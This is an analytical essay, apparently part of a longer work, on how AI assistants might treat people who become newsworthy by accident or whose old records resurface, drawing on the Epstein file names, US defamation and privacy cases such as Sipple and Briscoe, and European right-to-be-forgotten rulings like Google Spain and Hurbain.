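A name can appear beside a criminal's in an official file for reasons unrelated to the crime. By February 2026 the US Justice Department had released a vast collection of records about the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. After two members of Congress objected to its redactions, the department revealed more names. According to NOTUS, these included 16 on a list that had previously shown only Epstein and his convicted co-conspirator Ghislaine Maxwell. On 10 February Representative Ro Khanna, one of the two members who had objected, read out six names in the House of Representatives and called them "wealthy, powerful men" whom the department had hidden.

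Four of the six had no apparent connection to Epstein. In The Guardian's *Four Men In Unredacted Files Named By Ro Khanna Have No Ties*, a Justice Department spokesperson says the list was a photo lineup that federal prosecutors in New York had used in an investigation. The deputy attorney general wrote that some of the men were "completely random people", CBS News reports. Two of the four told The Guardian they had never known Epstein, and one asked how he could clear his name. Khanna replied that he wished the department had explained the list earlier. Scripps News' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026) reports that in November the Republican-led committee also faulted the administration for botching the release.

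Attribution usually makes it safer to report an allegation, but it would have helped little here. On 10 February an assistant could have accurately written that a congressman had named one of these men as someone in the Epstein files, and most readers would have drawn a false conclusion. Khanna had offered no evidence against the six and had said that appearing in the files did not equate to criminal wrongdoing, as NOTUS reported. WRTV's *Rep. Ro Khanna reveals 6 individuals whose names were redacted* (2026) notes that members of Congress are generally protected from legal liability for official statements. Khanna's willingness to name the men in the House was therefore weak evidence that anyone had checked the list.

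An assistant should check why a name appears in a document before repeating it. The other two men were prominent businessmen, and the files contained more about them than their names. One document showed emails between Epstein and Sultan Ahmed bin Sulayem, who has since resigned as chief executive of the ports company DP World. In another, from 2019, the FBI called the retail billionaire Leslie Wexner a "co-conspirator". WRTV reported that, according to Wexner's legal representative, prosecutors had said Wexner was neither a co-conspirator nor a target. An assistant can describe both documents, include Wexner's response and make clear that exchanging emails shows contact, which isn't a crime. The list contained nothing comparable for an assistant to report. CBS News noted that the list's purpose was unclear and that it didn't appear to include allegations.

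If a user asks whether one of the four men is in the Epstein files, answering only "yes" would mislead, and refusing to answer might confirm the user's suspicion. The assistant should explain that he was in a photo lineup and that the Justice Department says he has nothing to do with Epstein. The two men who spoke to The Guardian also acknowledged past arrests for unrelated matters, which may be why police had their photographs, but the assistant can correct the error without mentioning the arrests. If the user only asks who the man is, the assistant has no reason to mention Epstein.

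## People known for one viral moment or one news event

When Representative Ro Khanna read six names aloud in the House, at least four people with no apparent link to Epstein became national news within hours. People who go viral, or who happen to be near a crime or a crash, can become widely known just as fast. Dividing people into public figures and private individuals fails in these cases because someone who was private the day before is now part of a public event.

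Suppose a wedding guest falls into the cake during a live stream and 40 million people watch the clip. Treating her as a public figure would let an assistant discuss her debts and her divorce because of one accident, while treating her as a private individual would stop it from explaining a video that the user has already seen.

An assistant can easily make the first mistake when it relies on the guest's search results. She may have hundreds of pages about the cake and none about anything else, whereas a senator's bad week takes up a few lines among years of votes and speeches. An assistant that summarises what it finds will therefore describe ten seconds of the guest's life as if they were all of it. The number of pages about her also makes her look far more prominent than the water board member, who has real power but almost no coverage.

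### Attention sought, earned or suffered

A man who films himself swimming in a city fountain and posts the clip wants an audience, so he can expect people to discuss the stunt. A woman who pulls a stranger off a railway line does something newsworthy, but she does it to help the stranger. People can ask what she did and whether the reports are accurate, but the rescue is no reason to ask about her health.

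The rescued stranger has done nothing for outsiders to judge. He may have had an epileptic seizure or meant to die, and an assistant that speculates about which could hurt him badly. A passenger who saw the rescue is relevant only as a witness, and only if someone disputes what happened.

People can move between these groups. The rescuer takes on a public role in rail safety if she tours the country campaigning for platform barriers, but not if she only answers a reporter's questions on the platform.

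### Bad luck in defamation law

In Gertz, the Supreme Court expected involuntary public figures to be very rare, and judges have disagreed since about who belongs in the category.

Ilya Wolston's aunt and uncle pleaded guilty to espionage after an investigation of Soviet agents in the late 1950s. Wolston travelled to New York several times to testify before a grand jury, but in July 1958 he missed an appearance because of depression. When his pregnant wife became hysterical on the witness stand, he agreed to plead guilty to contempt of court. Fifteen newspaper stories covered the episode over six weeks, and then he mostly returned to private life. In 1974 a Reader's Digest book listed him as a Soviet agent, although nobody had ever indicted him for spying.

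In Wolston v. Reader's Digest (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Wolston was not a public figure. He had been "dragged unwillingly into the controversy", had never discussed it with the press and had not tried to influence anyone's opinion. The Court accepted that his contempt case was newsworthy, but said newsworthiness alone doesn't make a private individual a public figure. It also refused to treat everyone who commits a crime as a public figure on matters related to the conviction, because that would create an "open season" on them.

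Merle Dameron was the only air traffic controller on duty at Dulles airport, near Washington, when an airliner crashed into a mountain in 1974, killing 92 people. Eight years later, *The Washingtonian* magazine wrote in an article on air safety that controllers had received partial blame for the crash. Dameron denied any fault and sued. Judge Mikva, writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in *Merle W. Dameron v. Washington Magazine, Inc* (1985) that Dameron had become a public figure "by sheer bad luck", though only for discussion of that crash. He lost because he hadn't alleged actual malice.

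The reasons for treating public figures differently apply poorly to the controller. He had not sought attention, and he was hardly seeking influence when he testified at a public inquiry. The better argument for the ruling is that people who fly need to know why an airliner crashed, and nobody can explain that without discussing what he did, though a false account of it wouldn't help them.

In *Ida Maxwell Wells v. G Gordon Liddy* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit declined to follow *Dameron*, remarking that "bad luck is relatively common". Wells was a secretary at the Democratic National Committee in 1972, when burglars working for President Nixon's re-election campaign broke into its Watergate offices. One burglar had a key to her desk. Liddy, who helped plan the break-in, later gave speeches that could be understood as linking her to a prostitution ring.

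Under the Fourth Circuit's test, an involuntary public figure must have been a central figure in a significant public controversy and a regular focus of news coverage. The person must also have done something, or failed to do something they should have done, when a reasonable person would have expected publicity. Wells did not qualify. One of the two main books promoting the theory mentioned her on six of about 500 pages, and the other on three. Her few interviews over 27 years didn't make her a public figure either, because reporters had approached her and she had only told them what she witnessed.

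Even when the test requires foreseeable publicity, people can become public figures by doing their jobs. Carey Lohrenz became one of the US Navy's first two female combat pilots while the country was debating whether women should fly in combat. According to Judge Rogers (2003), Lohrenz argued that she was only doing her job and was at most peripheral to the dispute. The court in Washington nevertheless found that she became a limited-purpose public figure by choosing the combat role (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Former female Navy lieutenant a public figure, court rules*, 2003). In *A Family Affair?*, Strasser (2013) blames the Supreme Court's unclear criteria for inconsistent lower-court rulings like these.

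An assistant doesn't have to settle the dispute, because a false statement about Dameron is no more excusable than one about Wells. Even a court that considered Dameron a public figure confined that status to the crash, so its ruling doesn't support discussing his marriage.

### Oliver Sipple

Privacy law has sometimes allowed publicity about more than the event itself. On 22 September 1975, Sara Jane Moore aimed a revolver at President Gerald Ford outside a San Francisco hotel. Oliver Sipple, a former Marine in the crowd, grabbed or struck her arm as she was about to fire, and the attempt failed. Newspapers across the country called him a hero.

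Sipple was gay, and his family didn't know. The first reporter to interview him realised this during their conversation. Sipple asked that reporter and others to leave it out, and they did, according to the San Francisco Press Club's *Caen 'outed' SF man who saved Ford's life*. The California Sun reports that the gay rights activist Harvey Milk then tipped off Herb Caen, a columnist at the *San Francisco Chronicle*, without Sipple's permission. Milk wanted the public to see that a gay man could be a hero. Caen's column of 24 September mentioned a gay bar that Sipple liked and his work on Milk's election campaign. The next day, the *Los Angeles Times* published a story about whether the White House was shunning him.

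Six days after the column appeared, Sipple sued the *Chronicle*, the *Los Angeles Times* and several papers outside California. He said that his parents, brothers and sisters had learned of his sexuality from the coverage and had abandoned him. The out-of-state papers escaped because the California courts had no jurisdiction over them. A judge dismissed the rest of the case in 1980 without a trial, and Presiding Judge Caldecott (1984), in *Sipple v. Chronicle Publishing Co*, upheld the dismissal for two independent reasons:

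- **The fact was not private.** Hundreds of people in several cities knew that Sipple was gay. He had marched in gay parades, gay magazines had printed his name, and he conceded that he would have told anyone who asked.
- **The fact was newsworthy.** The court thought the papers had legitimate political aims, which were to challenge the stereotype of gay men as timid and weak, and to ask whether the president was prejudiced against them.

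Sipple replied that he had never meant to become a public figure. The court answered by citing a comment in the Restatement, under which publishers may satisfy curiosity about "heroes, leaders, villains and victims". Under the same comment, the permitted publicity can extend beyond the event and include, to some reasonable extent, facts that would otherwise be purely private.

The first reason treats everyone who might learn a fact as one audience. The people who saw Sipple at a parade mostly belonged to a community in which his sexuality was unremarkable, but his parents did not. *Commentary on Sipple v. Chronicle Publishing Co* introduces a feminist rewriting of the judgment, in which telling some people a fact doesn't end a person's privacy towards everyone else. *A Social Networks Theory of Privacy* (Strahilevitz, 2005) proposes that courts use research on how information spreads to decide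 whether someone who has shared a fact can still expect privacy. On that approach, the number of people who knew about Sipple would matter less than whether the news was likely to reach his family without newspaper coverage. Apparently it hadn't reached them before the coverage, even though he had been open about his sexuality in San Francisco.

The argument about prejudice is better, since voters should know if a president snubbed a man for being gay. But the evidence was thin, because Milk was speculating about a missing phone call only two days after the attack. The argument about stereotypes is too broad, because it would mean that any member of a despised group who did something admirable lost the right to keep that membership private. Milk could have made his point by pointing to gay veterans who were willing to be named.

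Some scholars would defend the result because they distrust courts that punish true speech. *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* warns that most justifications for privacy limits on speech would also support other restrictions. In *The Limits of Torts Privacy*, Richards (2011) expects the tort of disclosure to have only limited use online and suggests alternatives such as the law of confidentiality. These are serious objections to Sipple's lawsuit, but they don't apply to the reporters who chose to keep his secret. An assistant can also choose to keep such a secret without a change in the law.

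The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2009) discusses Sipple's case alongside later rulings against people whose material had appeared online, including a California decision about a MySpace post. Anyone who goes viral now probably has years of old posts, and on this reasoning few of those posts are private. An assistant that searched them for background on a hero would be doing what Caen did, only much faster.

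### Wikipedia's rule and Meta's

Wikipedia and Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, both have working rules for people like Sipple. Under Wikipedia's policy on living people, editors should generally avoid writing a separate article about someone if three conditions all hold:

- reliable sources cover the person only in connection with one event
- the person otherwise keeps a low profile and is likely to go on doing so
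- the event was not significant, or the person's part in it was small or poorly documented

Editors usually cover such a person in an article about the event, if there is one. The wedding guest would meet every condition. John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan, is also known for one event, but that event was significant and his role in it was central.

Wikipedia's policy protects people mainly by keeping editors from creating biographies of them. An AI assistant can't copy that approach directly because users choose the topics. If a user types the guest's name and asks for her life story, the assistant has to decide whether to write the article that Wikipedia's editors would have declined to create.

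Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy governs attacks on people and allows harsher comments about public figures. It defines public figures as senior officials and candidates, people with more than a million followers, and anyone who receives substantial news coverage. The last group would include many people who went viral by accident, so Meta gives extra protection to "limited scope public figures", such as journalists, activists and people who became famous "through involuntary means".

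Dameron lost protection in defamation law when the court called him an involuntary public figure, whereas Facebook gives involuntary public figures more protection than other public figures. Tech Newsday's *Facebook To Change Rules On Attacking Public Figures* (2021) reports that Facebook removed posts mocking George Floyd's death because it counted him as an involuntary public figure. Insurance Journal (2021) reports that Facebook added journalists and activists to the category that October because they are in the public eye for their work, not their personas.

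The extra protection has gaps. Meta removes claims about the sexual activity of an adult who became famous involuntarily, unless they are part of a criminal allegation. It removes claims about romantic relationships or sexual orientation only when they are about private minors, minors who became famous involuntarily, or private adults who report them. A post revealing that someone in Sipple's position today was gay could therefore stay up under this policy, though it might break another of Meta's rules. In 2021 Facebook refused to publish a list of involuntary public figures and said it would assess people case by case, so a man in a viral video might not know which rules protected him.

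### A concert camera in July 2025

On 16 July 2025, the big screen at a Coldplay concert near Boston showed a man in the audience with his arms around a woman. They quickly hid, and the singer joked that they were either having an affair or very shy. A spectator's clip spread worldwide, and people online soon identified the man as the chief executive of Astronomer, a US software company, and the woman as its head of human resources. The company opened an investigation. He resigned within days, and she left later that month.

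The chief executive had power over everyone at the company, including the woman beside him. Employees had good reason to ask whether he had a relationship with the person who would handle complaints about him. An assistant can therefore name him and describe the clip, the investigation and his resignation, but it shouldn't present the singer's joke as proof of an affair. The reasons for discussing the executive don't extend to his wife and children, who had no role in running the company.

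The head of human resources had a narrower public role. Her position and resignation are also relevant because staff needed to trust her department, but she answered to him and had less power. Months later, she told newspapers that she had received death threats and had already separated from her husband. An assistant can report what she chose to say, but under the reasoning in Wells, describing her own experience to reporters wouldn't open the rest of her life to discussion.

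Online users also misidentified another woman in the clip as a third employee, but the company said that employee had not been at the concert. An assistant therefore has nothing to discuss about her part in the event except the mistake. If a user asks whether she was in the video, it should say that she wasn't and that her employer confirmed this. If the user asks only who she is, mentioning the concert would spread the false connection.

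### Naming the wrong person

A wrong identification can look well researched. In June 2020, a video from a trail near Washington showed a cyclist grabbing at young people who were putting up flyers about the killing of George Floyd. The police asked for help identifying him but at first gave the wrong date. People online found a man whose fitness app showed a ride on the trail on that date, accused him and posted his address. The police corrected the date and later charged someone else.

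The cyclist wrongly identified as the person in the video had ridden the trail on the date the police gave. But hundreds of people probably used the trail that day without recording it, so finding one rider in an app is very weak evidence of who was in the video. An assistant with web search could make the same match in seconds, and its fluent explanation might make the match seem stronger than it was.

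Chatbots also repeat names that others have invented. In December 2025, a bystander disarmed a gunman during the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Grok credited a different man, whose name seems to have come from a fake news article. The mistake took credit from someone who had risked his life, although it accused nobody of a crime.

An assistant should not name a person in a viral video by matching a face, a car or a ride record. If the police or an established outlet has named someone, it can say who made the identification and how. In the first hours, the most accurate answer is often that nobody has reliably identified the person yet. Even a user who insists on a guess can usually wait a day, and a wrong guess may force an innocent person whose address is online to leave home that night.

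### The event but not the life

For all these people, a policy could let an assistant discuss the event, the person's part in it and its direct consequences, but nothing else about them. Strangers are interested in them because of the event, and an accurate account of it usually satisfies that interest. This rule is narrower than the Restatement's comment about heroes and victims, and close to what the court allowed in Dameron.

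Deciding which facts belong to an event takes some judgement. Milk would have said that Sipple's sexuality was part of the story, because it might explain the president's silence. An assistant can check whether the account would mislead without the fact. A reader who learns that a bystander struck an attacker's arm understands what happened on the street without knowing the bystander's sexuality. The lawsuit later made the disclosure part of legal history, so an assistant can explain it to someone who asks about Sipple now.

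The limit has to be relaxed when the person has a public role. If a viral video shows a police officer hitting a driver, earlier complaints about his use of force are relevant to whether he is fit to be an officer, even though they are not part of the event. A person can also take on a public role after the event. If the wedding guest raises $200,000 from strangers for her supposed injuries, an earlier fraud conviction matters to the people sending her money.

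An assistant often doesn't need to name people to discuss a news event. After a Little League manager in California turned out to have a long history of sexually abusing children, eight former players and two assistant coaches sued over the publication of a team photograph. LexPlug's *M. G. v. Time Warner, Inc*, a summary of the 2001 ruling, explains that publishing such a picture may violate privacy if the event is newsworthy but the identities of the people shown are not. An assistant can describe the abuse and the league's failures without identifying any of the players.

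Lake Tahoe News (2013) reports that a California court sided with a newspaper that had named a boy who suffered brutal abuse in 2009. The boy's lawyer argued that the abuse was newsworthy but his name wasn't. The newspaper's editor said that a relative had supplied the name and that the community had shown the boy great goodwill. A name may help neighbours who want to send money or letters, but it is much less useful to a stranger who asks an assistant about the case years later, and it could come up whenever the boy applies for a job.

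Leaving out a name also doesn't guarantee anonymity. *The Washingtonian* never named Dameron, but people who remembered the crash could tell whom it meant. If an assistant omits the wedding guest's name but gives her town, her employer and the date, the omission does little to protect her.

Requests that give only a name are harder. Suppose a landlord asks who a woman is, and every search result is about her falling into the cake as a guest at a wedding. An assistant can say that it found no public role for her and leave out the fall, since it has no bearing on whether she pays rent. The landlord may see the same results in a search engine and trust the assistant less because its answer seems evasive, but introducing her through the fall would be worse for her. If a man published a clip of himself in a fountain under his own name, the assistant can mention it.

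Sometimes the user is the person being discussed. The wedding guest might write, "I'm the woman in the cake video. What are people saying about me, and how do I make it stop?" Refusing to discuss her wider life would make no sense, since the limit exists to protect her. But the assistant can't check who she is, so it should choose help that would do no harm if she were lying. It can summarise the main coverage, draft takedown requests and help her explain the clip to her employer. If she mentions that new medication made her dizzy, it can include that in a statement for her. It shouldn't search for her home address to see whether anyone has posted it, because a stalker could make the same request, but it can show her how to look for it herself.

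People accused by mistake need a different kind of help, mostly with presenting evidence that they were somewhere else. Strangers suspected the cyclist near Washington because of his ride record, but he could use the same record to defend himself, since it showed that he rode the trail a day after the assault.

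## When a person stops being newsworthy

Fifteen years after the wedding guest fell into the cake, a search for her name may still return little except the clip. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents discussed above don't mention the passage of time, so they don't settle whether an assistant should still connect her with it. Courts have disagreed about similar questions for nearly a century, partly because a news story has several parts that age at different rates:

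- the record of what someone did
- the link between that record and the person's name
- interest in how the person lives now

When a health minister who closed forty small hospitals retires, the record of her decision remains valuable for as long as people live with the closures. Her name stays in that record because nobody can judge how ministers used their power without knowing which minister did what. Interest in her present life mostly ends when she leaves office. Her arthritis is now her own business, but a seat on the board of a hospital company would be a new role and raise new questions.

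Suppose a former child actor is now 45 and sells insurance. His films stay linked to his name because it is in the credits, and that link does him little harm. But his present life is private again. He may never have chosen fame, since parents usually make that decision for a six-year-old.

If a woman was convicted of shoplifting twenty years ago, the link between her and the conviction ought to fade. Researchers can use the court file to study sentencing without her name, and strangers never had much reason to ask how she lives.

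### American courts, from Melvin to Gates

Gabrielle Darley had worked as a prostitute before she was tried for murder and acquitted. She began to change her life in 1918, according to Quimbee's *Melvin v. Reid*, and later married and made friends who knew nothing of her past. In 1925 Dorothy Davenport Reid and others released *The Red Kimono*, a silent film about Darley's early life that used her maiden name.

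A California appeal court ruled in 1931 that Darley had a valid claim. The filmmakers could use the incidents in the trial record because they were already public, but they could not use her name, even though it was in the same record. The court's main reason was that society wants people to reform and should not push them back into their old lives. This reason fits a released convict better than it fits Darley, who had been acquitted.

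Nine years later, a federal appeals court was less protective of a former child prodigy. William James Sidis had lectured to mathematicians on four-dimensional bodies at 11 and graduated from Harvard at 16. He came to hate the attention, hid his identity and took clerical jobs that needed no special talent. In 1937 *The New Yorker* found him in a rented room in Boston and described its untidiness, his odd laugh and his collection of streetcar transfers.

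Sidis didn't claim that any of this was untrue. Judge Clark (1940), in *Sidis v. F-R Pub. Corporation*, called the article "a ruthless exposure of a once public character" but ruled for the magazine. He thought the public still had a legitimate interest in whether Sidis had fulfilled his early promise. He also thought a court would be unwise to ban talk about neighbours and public figures that people plainly enjoy, unless it was intimate enough to outrage the community's sense of decency.

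Neither reason justifies much of the article. One sentence could have told readers that Sidis had given up mathematics and become a clerk, and describing his laugh added nothing to that answer. The argument from popular taste would justify publishing details of anyone's life that readers found entertaining. Clark conceded that Sidis would have won under the stricter standard of Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, whose 1890 article largely founded American privacy law. They wanted to protect private matters that had no legitimate connection with a person's fitness for public office, which is close to the role-relevance test. If a user asks what became of the child actor, an assistant following their standard could say that he made his last film at 14 and left the business, without naming his employer.

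In 1956 Marvin Briscoe and another man hijacked a truck carrying four bowling-pin spotters in Kentucky and fought a gun battle with the police. Eleven years later, a *Reader's Digest* article on truck theft described the crime and named Briscoe. Briscoe said that he had long since reformed, and that his friends and his 11-year-old daughter abandoned him when they read it.

In *Briscoe v. Reader's Digest Association, Inc.* (1971), the California Supreme Court unanimously let Briscoe's lawsuit over an article naming him as a hijacker go ahead. Justice Peters's opinion is still the best explanation of why a person's name stops being newsworthy before the facts of the case do. Naming a suspect soon after a crime warns other people and may bring witnesses forward, but it does neither once the case is over and the offender is free. The facts of the hijacking could still teach readers how such crimes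 happen, but readers would learn as much without the hijacker's name.

Peters allowed two kinds of exception. A few people, such as political assassins, are so fixed in public memory that they never become anonymous again, and others draw new attention by something they do later. He left it to a jury to decide whether Briscoe had reformed, whether naming him was highly offensive, whether the magazine had been reckless about that, and whether it had an independent reason to print his name.

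Most of this protection disappeared in 2004. Steve Gates had been an assistant manager for a California car dealer who arranged the murder of a man who was suing his parents' dealership. Gates pleaded guilty in 1992 to being an accessory after the fact and went to prison. In 2001 a television documentary about the murder reported his plea and showed his photograph. By then he had lived quietly and lawfully for years, and he later obtained a court certificate of rehabilitation.

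In *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004), the California Supreme Court rejected Gates's privacy claim. The U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in *Cox* that states can't punish accurate reports of public court records, and it had never suggested that the age of a record mattered. In the cases it had heard, it had also refused to let states punish the press for naming rape victims and juvenile offenders. The California judges concluded that an adult convict's wish for anonymity could hardly deserve more protection than theirs. They overruled *Briscoe* to the extent that it conflicted with the U.S. Supreme Court's rulings.

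The judges didn't decide whether Gates would have had a claim over facts from outside public records. They also quoted the Restatement's comment that pointing out a person's "present location and identity" raises a different problem from publicising an old record. An assistant that tells a user about a 1992 guilty plea is repeating the record, but if it adds the man's current employer and neighbourhood, it raises that second problem. Like *Sipple*, *Gates* only limits whom a court can punish, and doesn't give anyone a reason to bring up an old conviction.

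### Google Spain and the regulators' criteria

European law developed in nearly the opposite direction because of search engines. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper, *La Vanguardia*, printed two official notices about an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Google Spain* (2014) that he could ask Google to remove the links from results for his name, although the notices had been lawful and the newspaper could keep them online.

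The court reasoned that searching for someone's name gives any user a structured profile of that person, which would otherwise be very hard to assemble. The person's privacy therefore normally outweighs both Google's business interest and its users' curiosity, unless the person's role in public life gives the public a strong interest in finding the information.

Delisting is a narrow remedy that removes a page only from the results of searches for a person's name. As the High Court's *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018) explains, Google may still return the same page in response to other searches. Someone who searches for Spanish property auctions in 1998 can find the notice, but an employer who searches for an applicant's name won't find it that way.

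In November 2014 the EU's data protection regulators, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, issued criteria for deciding requests to delist search results. The criteria, none of which decides a case alone, include whether the person has a role in public life or is a child, whether the information is accurate and up to date, and whether it concerns working life or something more sensitive. They also include what harm the link does, whether the person agreed to publication, and whether journalists or a public authority published the page. For crimes, they favour delisting results about minor offences from long ago over results about serious or recent ones.

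The regulators suggest judging public roles by asking whether access to the information would protect people against improper public or professional conduct. This test works better for old events than asking how famous someone was. A surgeon struck off for operating while drunk may never have been famous, but a patient could be harmed if he returned to practice and nobody could find the ruling.

### Two businessmen with old convictions

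The High Court in London applied these criteria in 2018 to two businessmen, whom it called NT1 and NT2 so that the judgment would not defeat its own purpose. Inforrm's *NT1 and NT2 v Google Inc* (2018) describes it as the first English ruling on the right to be forgotten. Both convictions were "spent", which means that under a 1974 law on rehabilitation the men were to be treated, for most purposes, as if they had never been convicted. The judge reached opposite results:

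| | NT1 | NT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Conspiracy to account falsely | Conspiracy to carry out surveillance |
| Sentence | Four years | Six months |
| Plea | Convicted after a trial | Guilty |
| Attitude since | No remorse, and misled the court | Genuine remorse |
| Present work | Still in business, where his honesty matters | A quite different field |
| Result | Links stay | Google must delist |

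NT1's crime involved dishonesty in business, and he was still in business, so it was useful for people dealing with him to know about it. NT2's crime had little bearing on his current work. One of the eleven pages NT2 complained about also misleadingly suggested that he had made money from his crime and hidden it from creditors.

Remorse is the weakest consideration. A man who was wrongly convicted will keep denying his guilt, and an approach that weighs remorse counts his denial against him. Remorse is also nearly useless to an assistant, which can't question anyone under oath. But an assistant can often establish what the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the person does now, and those facts would support the same conclusion whether or not the conviction was right.

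### A doctor in a newspaper archive

Delisting leaves the source unchanged, but the European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) went further and concerned the source itself. In 1994 the newspaper *Le Soir* reported that a doctor, known in the case as G., had caused a crash while under the influence of alcohol, killing two people and injuring three. He received a suspended prison sentence in 2000 and legal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008 *Le Soir* put its archive online for free, and the 1994 article became the first Google result for his name.

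G. was still practising and feared losing his patients. The newspaper refused his request to remove or anonymise the article but asked Google to delist it, apparently without reply. Belgian courts then ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace G.'s name with an X in the digital version. Tomlinson (2023) reports in *Case Law, Strasbourg* that the Grand Chamber of the European court upheld the order by 12 votes to 5.

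The judges began from the principle that archives should stay "authentic, reliable and complete", and noted that they had never before approved a measure altering a lawful article. They then weighed seven things:

- the nature of the information
- the time since the events and since publication
- whether the information is of interest today
- how well known the person is, and how he has behaved since
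- the harm that continued availability does
- how easily people can find the article in the archive
- the effect on freedom of the press

In G.'s case, the offence was tragic but not so grave that it would remain significant however much time passed. No other coverage of it existed, he was unknown to the public, and he first complained 16 years after the article appeared. The judges thought that leaving the article freely available could give him a "virtual criminal record".

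Ni Chinneide (2023), in *Hurbain v Belgium*, defends the result as a fair balance. Media Defence's *Judgment in Hurbain v Belgium* calls it an unnecessary extension of *Google Spain* that harms press freedom and archives. The critics have the better argument about the archive. G. suffered mainly because people found the article by searching for his name, and publishers and search engines could have prevented that without changing its text. But applying the ruling to an assistant does less damage, because an assistant that leaves out G.'s name changes nothing in *Le Soir*, and historians can still read whatever the newspaper keeps.

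The European court also explained why search engines may owe people more than newspapers do. A newspaper publishes information, while a search engine mainly helps users find everything about a person and build a profile. An assistant writes its own sentences, like a publisher, but when a user asks "Who is Dr G.?" it also finds the information and assembles the profile. The High Court likewise refused to treat Google's handling of the links as journalism. A developer would therefore have a weak case for claiming a newspaper's freedom to keep names from old stories available.

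### Moving on, and who benefits

The best argument for letting names fade from public discussion is that old conduct is poor evidence of present character. If a woman stole a coat at 19 and is now 39, a landlord who learns about the theft will probably give it more weight than it deserves. Society also gains if people with convictions can find work and homes. English law supports this by letting convictions become spent, and an assistant that volunteers a spent conviction to an employer partly undoes that protection.

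Historians and journalists can reply that nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. If the shoplifter runs for city treasurer at 50, a voter might reasonably ask about her honesty, though a theft at 19 would be a weak reason to reject her. This is a strong objection to destroying records but a much weaker one to leaving the conviction out of an answer, because the assistant can include it once she becomes a candidate.

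Another objection is that the right to move on may mostly benefit people with lawyers. A politician could present an old corruption scandal as a painful memory, and a company director could have reports of his frauds removed just before he looks for new investors. NT1 tried something like this and lost, but only after a trial in which the judge could test his evidence. When a company handles a request privately, no opponent is there to point out what the applicant left out, and the investors who would have wanted the information never learn that it was removed.

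The distinction between record, name and present life answers much of this objection. Conduct in a position of power should stay linked to the person's name permanently, because the link makes the record useful. The retired minister should never be able to separate herself from the hospital closures or from a bribe she took to approve them. The case for letting the link fade is strongest for people who never had such power and whose offence has little bearing on what they do now. This test is also easier for a developer to apply than a judgment about who deserves forgiveness.

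One difficult case is a volunteer football coach with a 25-year-old conviction for assaulting a child. He isn't famous and has little power in the ordinary sense, but parents have an urgent interest in knowing about the conviction. Official background checks protect children better than a chatbot, which may confuse him with another man. But if a parent asks and a reliable source clearly identifies the coach, the age of the conviction is a bad reason to withhold it.

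### What assistants add to the problem

A model's knowledge of a person stops at the date its training data ends. If prosecutors charge a nurse with stealing drugs in March, the data ends in June, and a jury acquits her in October, a model without web search can report only the charge, and may still describe it in the present tense a year later. Even if the acquittal came before the cutoff, arrests often get more coverage than acquittals, and Staufer's finding that models retain more about people with a larger web presence suggests that a model is more likely to report the arrest.

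Corrections have a similar weakness. When a newspaper fixes an error, later readers see the new text, but a model trained on the old text may still repeat the error. The same could happen with anonymised articles. *Le Soir*'s archive had been free to read for years before the court ordered the change, so a model trained on an older copy could still link G. to the crash after the newspaper had removed the name. Delisting wouldn't prevent this either, since the model can repeat what it has learned without a search engine.

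An assistant also tends to drop dates when it condenses several pages into a paragraph. Briscoe complained that the *Reader's Digest* article gave no date for his crime. It mentioned dates from 1965 onwards and described what hijackers were doing "today", so readers could easily assume that his crime was recent. "He hijacked a truck" and "He hijacked a truck in 1956, when he was a young man" are both accurate, but only the second lets a reader judge how much the crime matters.

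The order of facts in a summary can also mislead, because one event can overshadow the rest of a person's life, as in the wedding guest's search results. G. practised medicine for decades, but the article on the crash was the only one on *Le Soir*'s website that named him. An assistant that puts the most heavily documented fact first would introduce him as a drunk driver. An assistant that orders its answer by what the user needs would start with his specialty and his surgery's opening hours, and for most patients would leave out the crash.

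Old data can also cause errors in the other direction. A model may still describe the retired minister as in office and discuss her health as if she had duties. It may treat someone elected last month as a private individual and decline to discuss his record. Search easily corrects both mistakes because changes of office are usually well reported.

Before repeating an accusation, an assistant with search should look for the outcome by searching the name with words such as "acquitted", "dismissed" or "appeal". It should also give the date of anything it reports. If it finds no outcome, it can say so when the person holds a public role and the accusation concerns that role. But for the nurse, saying "I don't know how the case ended" still tells a prospective landlord that she was charged with theft. An assistant that can't check should leave the charge out unless the user already knows about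 it, in which case it should explain that its information may be out of date.

Someone who asks only how a 1956 truck hijacking in Danville ended doesn't need the names of the two men involved. If the user asks whether Marvin Briscoe was involved, an assistant can now confirm it, because his lawsuit became a leading case. Most people with an old conviction have no such lawsuit, and an assistant would do better not to search for a conviction when given only a name.

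### Asking a developer to remove a name

Some people can ask OpenAI to keep certain personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* bases the procedure on privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Information may qualify if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, criteria that closely follow the reasoning in *Google Spain*. For each request, OpenAI weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest.

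The person applies through OpenAI's Privacy Portal. BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* explains that applicants verify their account and identity, typically with a government-issued document or multi-factor authentication, then choose the option to remove personal data from ChatGPT responses. Checking identity is sensible because a rival could otherwise try to have a politician's achievements removed, but it may require applicants to give OpenAI more personal data, such as a passport.

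If OpenAI weighed the public interest as the High Court did, it would probably grant NT2's request and refuse NT1's. The retired minister's request should fail if she wanted the closures removed but succeed if she wanted her arthritis removed. The shoplifter's case should be easy. The nurse's would be easier still because she objects that the answer is incomplete, and adding the acquittal may be enough when a user already knows about the charge. The High Court similarly distinguished the right not to be remembered inaccurately from the wish to have accurate facts forgotten.

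Removing a fact from an assistant's answers resembles delisting more than erasure, because the web page stays online and the model may still retain the fact. The remedy may also apply only to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* excludes content it processes for business customers, including those who use its models through its API, so it is unclear whether a successful request would affect a tenant-screening service built on the same model. Blocking a name entirely, as ChatGPT has done for a few people, is cruder and also affects anyone else with that name.

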